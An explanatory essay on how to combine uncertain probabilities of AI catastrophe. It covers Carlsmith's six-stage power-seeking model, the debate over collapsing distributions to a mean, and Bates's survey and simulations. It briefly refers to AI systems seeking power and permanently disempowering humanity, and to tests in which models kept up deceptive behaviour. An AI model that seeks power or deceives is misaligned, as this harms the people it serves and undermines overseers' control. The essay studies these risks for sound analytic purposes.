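# Combining uncertain estimates of AI catastrophe risk: single probabilities or distributions

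## What is being estimated, and the kinds of uncertainty about it

Experts and research groups usually estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe as a single probability, such as a 10% chance that AI systems will kill or permanently disempower humanity before some date. Because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, this number is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. Analysts often calculate it by splitting the path to catastrophe into stages and multiplying the probabilities of the stages. They are seldom sure of those probabilities, and researchers disagree about how to handle this additional uncertainty.

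Someone who says that the risk is 10% but could be 1% or 40% might mean several things. They may think that the right figure is either 1% or 40%, with a 77% chance of the first and a 23% chance of the second, which averages to about 10%. They may have redone their calculation with optimistic inputs and then with pessimistic ones, without judging how likely those inputs are. Their answer may vary from week to week. Or they may think that the evidence rules out figures below 1% and above 40% but doesn't favour any figure in between.

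A probability stated without explanation can be misunderstood in the same way. The forum post *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* describes a hypothetical exchange in which a speaker announces a 90% credence in an AI catastrophe, and the listener asks how anyone could be so confident about something so unprecedented. The two may agree about AI and still misunderstand each other if they differ over how far a stated credence should already account for unmodelled uncertainty.

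### A fair coin, an unknown coin and an unknown object

First-order risk is the chance that an outcome occurs when everyone treats its probability as known. For example, before someone tosses a fair coin, nobody knows how it will land, but everyone accepts that the probability of heads is 1/2.

Suppose instead that the coin's bias, meaning its probability of landing heads, is unknown. It could be 0.2 or 0.9. A person who spreads credence over the possible biases faces higher-order risk, which means they are uncertain which probability is the right one to use and express that uncertainty in probabilities. If they spread their credence evenly from 0 to 1, the average is 1/2, and they would accept the same odds on a single toss as they would with the fair coin.

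The two coins call for different predictions over many tosses. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* (Halpern, 2018) gives an example from the philosopher Henry Kyburg. Anyone who gives heads a probability of 1/2 and treats the tosses as independent must also be more than 99.9% sure that a million tosses will produce between 498,000 and 502,000 heads. That confidence is correct for a fair coin but absurd for someone with no idea of the bias. If they instead spread their probability evenly over all possible biases, that range has a probability of only about 0.4%.

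For the last case, someone holds an object in a closed fist and announces a toss. The object may be a coin, a button or a marble, so "heads" may not be a possible outcome. One could still assign a weight to each possibility, but proponents of the idea of Knightian uncertainty claim that such weights would be invented, because no well-founded probability can be attached to this kind of uncertainty. The term goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who separated risk from uncertainty in 1921. Sunstein (2024) recounts this history in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* and notes that John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction the same year.

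People disagree about where to draw the line between the unknown coin and the unknown object. A strict Bayesian, who thinks that every uncertainty can be given a probability and that evidence should revise it, will treat the unknown object as another case of higher-order risk with a longer list of possibilities. Halpern, by contrast, represents even the coin's unknown bias as the set of all values from 0 to 1, without assigning weights to them.

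Authors also define these terms differently. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, finds four uses of "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by the size of the loss. *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (2022), a paper on automated planning, counts a case as "risk" even when the probabilities are unknown, as long as they could be recovered statistically. For Sunstein, Knightian uncertainty concerns outcomes that people can imagine but cannot assign probabilities to. On some readings, this would cover a coin of unknown bias but not a case where nobody can list the possible outcomes. *Dark Speculation* (2025) says that nobody can list all the relevant events for the most advanced AI, and treats this as a harder problem than Knightian uncertainty.

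Economists have terms that fit the three cases fairly well. In *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (2023), Aydogan, Berger and colleagues ran experiments with decks of red and black cards. A deck with equal numbers of each colour involves only what they call risk. A deck that is either 25% or 75% black, with unknown chances of each, adds "model ambiguity". A deck that is probably one of those two but may have some other composition involves "model misspecification", meaning that the right description may not be among those considered. They class a deck that is 25% or 75% black, with a known 50% chance of each, as risk alone, although it matches the definition of higher-order risk above.

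That last deck shows why the distinction between randomness and ignorance does not line up neatly with the others. Risk analysts call randomness aleatoric uncertainty and ignorance epistemic uncertainty. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains them with a die of which an observer has seen only three sides, one marked with a star and two blank. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe.) The roll is random, and the observer is also ignorant of what the other three sides show. Higher-order risk is often ignorance of this kind, but it can be purely random if a lottery chose the coin. First-order risk can also be ignorance. Once a fair coin has landed under somebody's hand, nothing random remains, but 1/2 is still the sensible probability for heads.

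Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly ignorance. Experts may know from a test that models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, but not know when a model would begin to deceive or how society would respond.

The psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth warned in 1985, in a passage reprinted in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), that analogies to coins and dice hide how rarely anyone knows precisely the process that generates real events. Anyone estimating AI risk has to describe that process before putting numbers on it.

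### How a staged estimate works

The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy or persuasion, and that make plans and understand what gaining power over people would bring them. Carlsmith asked how likely such systems were to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He divided the path to catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

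| Premise, given the ones above it | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
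| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying in this way is valid by the rules of probability:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

The premises need not be independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises. The 65% for the fourth premise, for instance, applies to a world where safe systems are much harder to build and the incentives to build are strong. Carlsmith remarks that these two conditions make large-scale failures a good deal more likely.

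He reported the product as about 5%, and said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all the premises. In May 2022 he wrote in an added note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The 2021 and 2022 debate about how to combine such numbers started from these figures, but they are not a guide to current forecasts, especially for the first premise, which rests on 2021 expectations about AI progress.

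Carlsmith acknowledged the weaknesses of this method, which critics call the "multiple stage fallacy", a term from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. People struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may treat the stages as less connected than they are. They may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise lowers the result. Someone who never goes above 90% can reach at most 53% with six premises and 28% with twelve, even if every premise is close to certain. A catastrophe could also happen with some premises false, so the product is a lower bound on the risk.

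None of this makes the multiplication wrong, and Carlsmith points out that an argument with very few premises can hide steps that all have to happen. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence, because he had tried to keep the two versions consistent and admitted that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

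Carlsmith's footnotes give a range similar to the one in the question about 10%, 1% and 40%. When he used low-end estimates for all the premises, the total fell to about 1%, and with high-end estimates it rose to about 40%. Cutting each of the six figures by only about a quarter, so that 65% becomes 50% and 40% becomes 31%, is enough to lower the product from 5% to 1%. He also tried drawing each input at random from a distribution. This narrowed the range a bit, as one would expect, since a draw is seldom low, or high, on every premise at once, but he cautioned that the exercise missed some of the correlations between premises. Separately, his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were most salient to him.

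These are different sorts of spread, and it is not obvious what any of them is a spread of. A coin has a physical bias that a long run of tosses would reveal, but a catastrophe that can happen only once has no property as plain as that, so "the right probability may be 40%" needs some interpretation. It could mean that the person would say 40% after learning a particular fact, such as how hard it is to build safe systems. Carlsmith offers another reading in passing, while discussing how to define an existential catastrophe. He finds it odd to have a 50% credence that one's own credence is above 90%, and more natural to have a 50% credence that six more months of thought would bring it above 90%. On either reading, higher-order risk concerns what somebody would believe if they knew more or had thought for longer.

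Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers put into a model, such as whether the third premise should get 40% or 30%. Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right stages and connections. Carlsmith names some possible routes that his chain leaves out, such as someone building dangerous systems from scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or systems that fall short of his definition seeking power. Kasirzadeh proposes a bigger change of structure. On her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions caused by AI weaken institutions, markets and public trust until a modest shock leads to a collapse from which society cannot recover. Carlsmith's chain cannot represent this process, whatever values its six percentages take.

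*Distributionally robust portfolio maximisation and marginal utility pricing* (2021) draws a similar distinction in mathematical finance. It uses "model ambiguity" for uncertainty about which model to choose from a specific family, whose members often differ only in their parameters, and "misspecification" for wider doubts about how to model the future at all. The paper argues that uncertainty about parameters rarely captures the real uncertainty a modeller faces. This applies to AI risk too, since a distribution over Carlsmith's inputs can look like a full account of his uncertainty while assuming that his six stages are the right ones. An analyst can also assign weights to alternative structures, and so treat the choice among them as higher-order risk, but only for structures that somebody has thought of.

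### Averages, and a distribution over a probability

Anyone who wants to reduce a spread of estimates to one figure has to choose an average, and that choice can matter more than the estimates themselves. The arithmetic mean of 1% and 50% is 25.5%. The median, or middle value, is also 25.5%, because the median of two estimates is by convention the point halfway between them. Adding a third estimate of 5% lowers the median to 5%, but lowers the mean only to about 19%.

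The geometric mean of odds works differently. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so 1% becomes 1 to 99, or about 0.0101, and 50% becomes 1 to 1. Multiplying the two gives 0.0101, and the square root of that is about 0.1005. Converting back, 0.1005 divided by 1.1005 is about 9%. (With three estimates one takes the cube root, and so on.)

The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to low estimates. If the person at 1% moves to 0.01%, it falls from 9% to 1%, while the arithmetic mean falls only from 25.5% to 25.0%. Which average suits a panel of experts depends on what their disagreement represents.

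To keep the whole spread, an analyst needs a distribution over a probability, which is a curve showing how much credence each value between 0% and 100% receives. The usual choice is the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves with two settings. The settings behave somewhat like counts of heads and tails already seen. Their ratio determines the mean, and their total determines how tightly the curve gathers around it. Equal settings always give a mean of 50%, but the shape of the curve depends on their size. When both are 1, the curve is flat, which is the even spread over biases for the unknown coin. Large equal settings produce a narrow hump at 50%, close to the fair coin. Equal settings below 1 concentrate the credence near 0% and 100%, which fits someone who is sure the coin is heavily weighted but has no idea which way.

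Likewise, someone who reports only "10%" could hold either a narrow or a wide distribution with that mean. With settings of 10 and 90, nearly all the credence lies between 4% and 18%. With settings of 1 and 9, the credence spreads much further. The median falls to about 7%, and there is a 1% chance that the right figure is above 40%.

Some think the person should collapse the distribution, meaning replace it with its mean, and act on that single number. Others would keep the distribution, because people with the same mean can face different situations and have different reasons to investigate further. Still others think the evidence about AI catastrophe doesn't support a precise probability, so the answer should be a range of probabilities without weights or a statement of how strong the evidence is in each direction.

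## The case for a single number

The argument for collapsing a distribution starts from the rules of probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the right probability of an AI catastrophe is either 3% or 15%, with a credence of three-quarters in the first figure and one-quarter in the second. By the law of total probability, their credence in the catastrophe is the average of the two figures, weighted by how much they believe each:

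P(catastrophe) = 3/4 × 3% + 1/4 × 15% = 2.25% + 3.75% = 6%

Someone who is certain that 6% is the right figure has the same credence. If the catastrophe can happen only once, these two people agree about how likely it is and would accept the same bets on it.

### Howard's rule for a single event

The calculation works only if "the right probability" means the number the forecaster would adopt on learning that it was right, whether that is 3% or 15%. In *Uncertainty about Probability*, the decision analyst Ronald Howard (1988) makes this true by definition. He treats a probability as a description of what someone knows about an uncertain event. Being uncertain about a probability then means being uncertain about a "definitive number", which the person would assign as the probability if they knew it.

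Howard, using nuclear power plant failure as his example, concludes that to be consistent, a person without further information must assign a single event the mean of their distribution over the definitive number. He rejects the median, which some had suggested. The forecaster's median is 3%, and it would still be 3% if the higher possibility were 90% instead of 15%, but the mean would rise to about 25%.

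Henry Kyburg's *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013), a 1987 conference paper later put online, gives a reason to obey this rule: a cunning bettor could exploit anyone who broke it. Suppose a person thinks a coin's bias is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9, which averages to 0.55, but gives heads a probability of only 0.45. They will accept £45 for a ticket that pays £100 on heads. The bettor buys one and also bets £35 at even odds that the bias is 0.2. Somebody then inspects the coin and announces the bias.

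- If it is 0.2, the person now values the ticket at £20. The bettor sells it back at that price and wins £35 on the other bet.
- If it is 0.9, the bettor sells the ticket back for £90 and loses £35.

Either way, the bettor pays £45 for the ticket and gets back £55, so a £10 profit is certain before anyone tosses the coin. Nobody will ever announce the right probability of an AI catastrophe, so a forecaster faces no such loss in practice. The example matters because it shows an inconsistency between the forecaster's credence in the event and their credences about its probability.

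### Why the spread does not change the choice

Agreeing about how likely a catastrophe is doesn't by itself show that two people should act alike. For that, the argument needs expected utility, which scores an act by the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability. If p is the probability of catastrophe under some act, then:

Expected utility = p × U(catastrophe) + (1 − p) × U(no catastrophe)

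The two utilities are fixed numbers, so an act's expected utility is a straight-line function of p. Averaging it over several values of p gives the same result as calculating it once at their average. Any act therefore has the same expected utility under two distributions with the same mean.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and a safeguard would certainly prevent it. Without the safeguard, the person who is sure of 6% faces an expected cost of 6. The forecaster faces an expected cost of 3 if the right figure is 3% and 15 if it is 15%, and the weighted average is again 6. Both should buy the safeguard at a price of 5 and refuse it at 7. The forecaster knows that a price of 5 would be too high if the right figure is 3%, but cannot use that fact without knowing which figure is right.

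In expected utility theory, caution belongs in the value given to outcomes, not in extra weight on the 15%. Someone who dreads a catastrophe more can count it as a loss of 1,000 units, but that raises the expected loss from 6 to 60 for both people. Giving the 15% extra weight means acting as though one thought it more likely than one does. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, similarly warn that regulatory decisions based on the tails of a distribution, instead of its mean, will typically waste scarce resources.

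The argument holds only if the person makes the choice once, without learning more beforehand, and cares about the probability only because they care which outcome occurs. People who dislike not knowing the odds, apart from disliking bad outcomes, do not meet the last condition.

### Savage and de Finetti on probabilities of probabilities

Some critics doubt that a distribution over a probability makes sense. But the statistician Leonard Savage took the idea seriously in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), because he saw a gap in his own theory. He imagined a person who thinks that all 32 possible sequences of five coin tosses are equally likely, but also that four or five heads are more likely than heads on both of the first two tosses. These opinions conflict, because six of the sequences contain at least four heads and eight begin with two heads. Most people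 would keep the first opinion because they feel surer of it. Savage's theory can be used to find the conflict, but it doesn't explain what it means to be "sure" of a probability.

Savage gives two reasons why second-order probabilities fail to fill the gap, and he credits the first to Max Woodbury. If the probability of an event is uncertain, one can take its average, which Savage calls the "composite" probability. He concludes that "nothing would have been accomplished", because this average would serve as the single number that the second-order probabilities were supposed to replace.

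His second reason is the threat of an infinite regress. If a credence of 6% needs a distribution to show how sure the forecaster is of it, then the weights of three-quarters and one-quarter seem to need distributions too, and so on. Savage thought that such a hierarchy would be very hard to interpret and would make the theory less realistic. It would not avoid the first problem either, because one could average over each level in turn, and in any usable theory those averages would converge on a single number.

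These objections do not remove the gap Savage began with, and he admitted he knew of no other way to make "sure" less vague. He also did not think that being sure of a probability of 1/2 means believing the coin is fair, since it might be a trick coin that always lands the same way.

In *Probabilism* (1989), the translation of a 1931 essay, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti denied that there is a right probability to be uncertain about, and called the idea "the myth of a true probability". He held that probability measures a person's own confidence, and that no experience can prove anyone's evaluation of a particular event right or wrong. If a forecaster says 6% and the catastrophe happens, that does not show that 6% was mistaken. He later wrote, in *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability* (1951), that prior probabilities express one's own belief, "which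 cannot be unknown to oneself".

That last claim is doubtful, even for someone who agrees that probabilities are personal. Savage wrote that he could determine only roughly his own probability that the next US president would be a Democrat. De Finetti's view also allows some odd opinions. He considers a numerologist who gives two lottery numbers chances of 9/10 and 8/10 of coming up. The rules of probability require only that the numerologist give at least a 7/10 chance to both coming up. De Finetti agrees that the numerologist seems crazy, but insists that nothing objective makes the opinion an error. A defender of the single number need not accept this view, because Howard's definition leaves open whether true probabilities exist.

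De Finetti still had to explain why a distribution is useful for a coin of unknown bias. He started from credences about the tosses themselves. A person judges the tosses "exchangeable" if they think the order of heads and tails doesn't affect how likely a sequence is. He showed that someone who judges a long series of tosses exchangeable has the same credences as someone who spreads credence over the possible biases and treats the tosses as independent once the bias is fixed. The distribution over biases therefore compactly describes what the person expects from many tosses. By the same reasoning, a distribution over the probability of an AI catastrophe that can happen only once would describe nothing beyond the credence itself, because the catastrophe isn't part of such a series.

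He also warned against using a flat distribution to represent having no opinion, remarking that not knowing the temperature is different from believing it is zero degrees. A forecaster who spreads their credence evenly from 0% to 100% has likewise expressed a definite opinion.

*Measuring Uncertainty*, an article in philosophical logic, answers the regress by interpreting the first-order probability as an objective chance, such as a coin's bias, and the second-order probability as somebody's credence about that chance. Because chances and credences are different, the step from one to the other gives no reason to add a third level. This works well for a coin, but it is harder to say what the objective chance of an AI catastrophe would be.

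Even where the reply succeeds, the spread can still be averaged. Kyburg considers a person who must decide whether to bet at even money that the tenth roll of a die will be a two, when the die may be loaded in several ways. He argues that the person needs a belief about that roll, because the bet depends on it and not on the long-run frequency. In ordinary circumstances, they can work out what to believe under each possible loading and combine these beliefs in the usual way, even though the loadings are physical facts about long-run frequencies and the weights on them are beliefs.

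Kyburg concludes that second-order probabilities contribute nothing conceptually to the analysis of uncertainty, but his argument does not justify keeping only the mean. He replaces the two levels with one joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of a die's loading and an outcome. He accepts that summarising it by separate distributions for the loading and the outcome can lose information. That information is irrelevant to a bet on one roll, but it may matter for other purposes.

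### A spread as a forecast of one's own credence

The forecaster's 3% and 15% make sense without a true probability if they are predictions of what the forecaster will later believe. Suppose the forecaster now puts the risk at 6% and expects to learn in the coming year whether AI systems can take over most AI research. They see a one-quarter chance that the systems can, which would raise their estimate to 15%, and a three-quarter chance that the systems can't, which would lower it to 3%.

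The average of these later credences must equal the present one, again by the law of total probability, this time applied to possible findings instead of possible probabilities. If a consistent forecaster thought the two results were equally likely, their credence would already be the average, 9%. People who expect new evidence to raise their estimate on average should raise it now.

This rule allows someone to be fairly sure which way their estimate will move. The forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that it will fall by 3 percentage points and a 25% chance that it will rise by 9, so the expected change is zero.

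The rule also limits what people can say about their own future views. In Carlsmith's example, someone has a 50% credence that six more months of thought would bring their credence above 90%. Their current credence must already be above 45%, because half the weight falls on figures above 90%. They could not consistently report 10% and describe the possible higher figures as uncertainty about the probability.

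Philosophers call this kind of consistency between present and future beliefs diachronic coherence. Brian Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, treats it as more fundamental than consistency at a single time. Skyrms also defends higher-order probabilities, and Kyburg lists him among those who think they help describe how beliefs change. Savage and de Finetti's objections have less force against that use, because what someone will believe next year is an ordinary uncertain fact.

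The rule assumes that the person's beliefs will change because of evidence or better reasoning. Carlsmith's estimate ranged widely with his mood, and an expected change of mood is no reason to revise an estimate now. Such a range describes how unsteady a judgment is, so it should not go into the average as though the person were going to learn something.

### When describing the uncertainty is worth the effort

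Official guidance in fields from terrorism to public health recommends that risk analysts quantify their uncertainty about probabilities and report it to decision makers. Cox, Brown and Pollock (2008) challenged this advice in *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* They argue that describing such uncertainty often has no value of information, meaning that it doesn't improve the decision. Their clearest case is when someone must choose a final action using the information available now.

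If the safeguard costs 2 units, the forecaster should buy it whether the right figure is 3% or 15%, so learning which is right wouldn't change the decision. If it costs 5, learning that the figure is 3% would change the decision. But a distribution with weights on 3% and 15% only describes the forecaster's ignorance in more detail, without showing which figure is right. A forecaster who has to decide today therefore needs only the mean.

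Howard's account also sets an upper bound on the expected value of knowing an event's definitive number, which is the expected value of knowing whether the event will occur. An analyst can therefore stop refining the event's probability if even perfect foresight about it would not change a decision.

Cox, Brown and Pollock's argument depends largely on the decision being final. A government that sets a rule for AI developers can usually tighten or relax it later, and may be able to commission research first. In such cases a spread can show where more research might change the decision, though the spread has no value if nobody acts on the findings.

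### Quantities that are not linear in the probability

The risk analysts Ali Mosleh and Vicki Bier identified a further limit. The spread can matter whenever the quantity of interest is not linear in the probability. Averaging worked for the safeguard because its expected benefit was a straight-line function of the risk. When the function is curved, its average over the possible probabilities generally differs from its value at the average probability.

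The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) gives the example of an event, such as a terrorist attack, that has a 15% chance of occurring in each of 20 years. The expected number of events is 3, even if the annual probability is uncertain with a mean of 15%, because the expected number is linear in the probability. But when the Council gave the annual probability a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard deviation of the number of events rose from 1.6 to 2.5. On those figures, the chance of no events rises from about 4% to 15%, and the chance of seven or more rises from about 2% to 10%, so an agency with the resources to handle six events would be badly misled if it relied on the mean.

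Questions about thresholds are also non-linear. If a regulator asks how likely the right figure is to exceed 10%, the forecaster must answer 25%, while the person who is sure of 6% must answer zero. A supporter of the single number can reply that this is a poor question, since both people face the same chance of catastrophe. That reply is fair for a one-off choice, but it doesn't help with the National Research Council's example, where the chances of the outcomes themselves differ.

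The same thing can happen with a catastrophe that occurs at most once, if the uncertain figure is an annual risk. Suppose the risk is the same every year for ten years. A risk known to be 6% a year gives a 46% chance of catastrophe over the decade. If the annual risk is instead either 3% or 15%, the ten-year risks are about 26% and 80%, and their average under the forecaster's weights is 40%. The law of total probability still gives a single number for the decade, which is enough for a choice made once at the start. But the forecaster has to work out the ten-year risk for each possibility before averaging, because averaging the annual risks first gives 6% a year and therefore 46% over the decade.

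## The case for keeping the distribution

The mean of a distribution can be the right number to bet on and still be far from most of the possibilities it averages. This happens easily when an estimate comes from multiplying the probabilities of several stages, because one low probability makes the product small, however high the others are. Alex Bates, a health economist, based an argument on this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), which he also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Froolow. He concluded that the risk is probably well below the usual estimates, and that funders should spend more on finding out whether it is.

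Bates entered a contest in which the Future Fund, a grant-maker, offered prizes for essays that changed its estimates of AI risk. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if advanced AI is invented, and said a figure such as 3% would make it change direction.

If four stages each have a probability of 60% and a fifth has 10%, their product is about 1.3%. Adding a sixth stage that is certain to happen leaves the product at 1.3%, so even the highest possible value can't make up for the low one. Bates thought that people overlook this because they expect high and low guesses to cancel out, as they tend to in a sum.

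### A method from the search for aliens

Bates took his method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is that the galaxy has so many stars that it ought to contain other civilisations, yet nobody has seen any. Researchers estimate the number of civilisations using the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of habitable planets where life begins. They usually enter a single best guess for each factor.

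To show what a single estimate leaves out, Sandberg and colleagues imagined nine factors that multiply to give the chance of a civilisation arising at any one star. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set to its midpoint of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion per star, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations. The probability that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they instead repeatedly drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time.

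Both calculations give an expected number of 100 civilisations. They give different chances of an empty galaxy because that chance is a curved function of the product, like the chance of seven or more attacks in the National Research Council's example. All the stars share the same unknown probability, so a low product makes a civilisation unlikely at every star. If the product is 1 in 200 billion, the galaxy has about a 61% chance of being empty.

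If there were only one star, the chance of a civilisation there would be one in a billion whether or not the factors were drawn at random. An AI catastrophe that can happen only once is like that single star. Bates listed the features that made the Fermi problem suitable for this method, including multiplied probabilities and uncertainty spanning several orders of magnitude, but he omitted the huge number of stars that share one unknown probability.

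The same gap affects an illustration that Bates quotes from Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018), a review of the Fermi paper. God flips a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average is 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none. One forum reader replied that this works for numbers of civilisations but not for probabilities. If the coin decides whether humanity faces a 3% or a 33% chance of extinction, the average of 18% is humanity's overall chance of extinction.

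For the real Drake equation, Sandberg and colleagues first drew each factor at random from its published estimates. This gave a mean of 53 million civilisations, a median of 100 and a 30% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy. They then used ranges based on their own reading of the science, which gave a mean of 27 million, a median of 0.32 and a 52% chance that humanity is alone.

The second result depends heavily on the width of the range for the rate at which life begins on a planet, which they gave a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. A critic on the forum thought it more reasonable to assume that life begins on between 1% and 100% of habitable planets. With that range, and changes to some other factors, the chance of an empty galaxy fell to 6%. Bates also had to decide where to get his ranges, and he used the first approach, drawing at random from other people's estimates.

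### Six uncertain stages

A small example shows how this kind of sampling affects a risk estimate. Suppose a catastrophe requires six stages, and each stage's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, independently of the others. This gives 64 equally likely combinations of probabilities.

| Stages at 0.9 | Combinations | Product | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 53% | 53% |
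| 5 | 6 | 5.9% | 35% |
| 4 | 15 | 0.66% | 10% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.07% | 1.5% |
| 2 or fewer | 22 | below 0.01% | 0.1% |

The mean of the 64 products is about 1.6%, and 57 of them are below it. The median is about 0.07%, less than a twentieth of the mean. So Bates is right that most of the possibilities have a risk far below the mean.

But the average itself has not moved. Someone who ignores the uncertainty and gives every stage its mean probability of 0.5 gets 0.5⁶, which is also 1.6%. This follows from a general rule for independent quantities:

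Mean of (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆) = mean of p₁ × mean of p₂ × … × mean of p₆

The one combination in which every stage is at 0.9 has a chance of only 1 in 64, yet it supplies more than half the mean. It offsets all the combinations with tiny products. Independent sampling therefore changes the median and leaves the mean as it was. A forecaster who started with 1.6% learns that the risk is probably much lower and could be 53%, but has no reason to think a catastrophe any less likely than before. (The rule fails if the stages depend on a common unknown.)

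### The survey and its headline

Bates searched online forums for models that broke AI catastrophe into stages, with a probability for each. He found only Carlsmith's, along with ten reviews containing different estimates for its stages. He adapted Carlsmith's stages to the Future Fund's question by assuming that advanced AI is invented and by separating AI that escapes control from AI that people deliberately use to cause a catastrophe. He then surveyed readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten. Forty-two people responded, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert.

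| Stage, given the ones above it | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use advanced AI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
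| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

The stage averages are geometric means of odds. When Bates asked respondents directly for the overall risk, the average was 23.2%, or 39.1% among the experts, fairly close to what their stage estimates imply.

He then ran 5,000 simulations. Each multiplied six answers, one picked at random for each stage, so it might combine one person's view of the incentives with another's view of how hard safety is. The geometric mean of odds of the products was about 1.6%, which Bates called the community's best guess after accounting for uncertainty. It matches the mean in the example above by coincidence. About 51% of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

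Bates cared more about this shape than about the 1.6%. He wrote that "means are misleading" for such estimates, and preferred to say the risk is more likely than not below 3%. Only a narrow majority of the simulations fell below 3%, and his own checks weaken the claim. The share was only 35% to 40% when he used the experts alone, or figures adapted from Carlsmith and his reviewers. When a reader asked about removing the most extreme answers, Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth for each stage, and the 1.6% rose to about 7%.

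### Where the 1.6% comes from

Bates attributes the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% to taking uncertainty into account, but figures he gave in the forum discussion suggest another explanation. The arithmetic mean of his 5,000 products was 9.65%. At a reader's request, he also multiplied the arithmetic means of the answers for each stage and got 9.74%. The two figures are almost identical, as expected for independent stages, so the sampling made practically no difference to the mean.

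The differences arise because the geometric mean of odds is sensitive to probabilities near 0 or 1. Near-certain answers such as 99.9% raise it sharply, which is why the product of the stage averages was 18.7% instead of 9.7%. In the simulated products, the extreme values are mostly tiny, and they lower the geometric mean of odds to 1.6%.

One critic, who worked at the FTX Foundation but had no part in judging the contest, argued that someone who has to bet should use the arithmetic mean. In his example, one coin is fair and another is equally likely to land heads 2% or 98% of the time. A player wins $80 if both land heads and otherwise loses $20. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, at which the bet appears to lose $11 on average, so a player who used it would turn down a good bet.

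Another reader found a conflict within the results. The simulation gave a 7.6% chance that the risk was above 35%. Those cases alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35%, or about 2.7%, to the probability of catastrophe, so the overall figure cannot be 1.6% if we take the simulated worlds and their weights at face value.

Bates replied that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds. He regarded both averages as partial summaries of the full distribution, and thought its shape mattered more than the choice between them. He also pointed to arguments for using the geometric mean of odds to pool forecasts, which is a separate question from how one person should average over possibilities. Even if those arguments are right, they give little support to the 1.6% estimate, because most of the products he averaged mixed answers from people who may have disagreed about everything else,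 and so weren't anyone's forecast.

Someone who accepted the simulation should therefore bet using a probability of 9.65%. This is lower than the Future Fund's 15%, but the difference is much smaller than the change Bates claimed.

### Whose uncertainty the spread represents

Mixing answers from different people can also change the mean. A forum reader imagined two respondents, Aida and Bjorn. Aida gives each of the six stages 10%, so her overall risk is one in a million. Bjorn gives each 99%, for an overall risk of 94%. If we think one of them is right but have no idea which, the risk is about 47%. If we instead choose between them separately at each stage, each stage averages 54.5% and the product is 2.6%. The second calculation assumes that whether Bjorn is right about one stage is independent of whether he is right about the next.

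Bates accepted that this was the strongest objection to his method. He looked for correlations between the answers to different questions and found more than chance would produce, mostly involving the difficulty of building safe systems. When he multiplied each respondent's own answers together instead of mixing answers from different people, the arithmetic mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to 2.3%. The comparison isn't exact because some people had skipped questions. Bates judged that mixing might have cut his result by about half, but he did not think this was fatal when the uncertainty spanned orders of magnitude. For someone choosing a figure to bet on, however, the correction removes the disagreement with the Future Fund, since 17.3% is slightly above its 15%.

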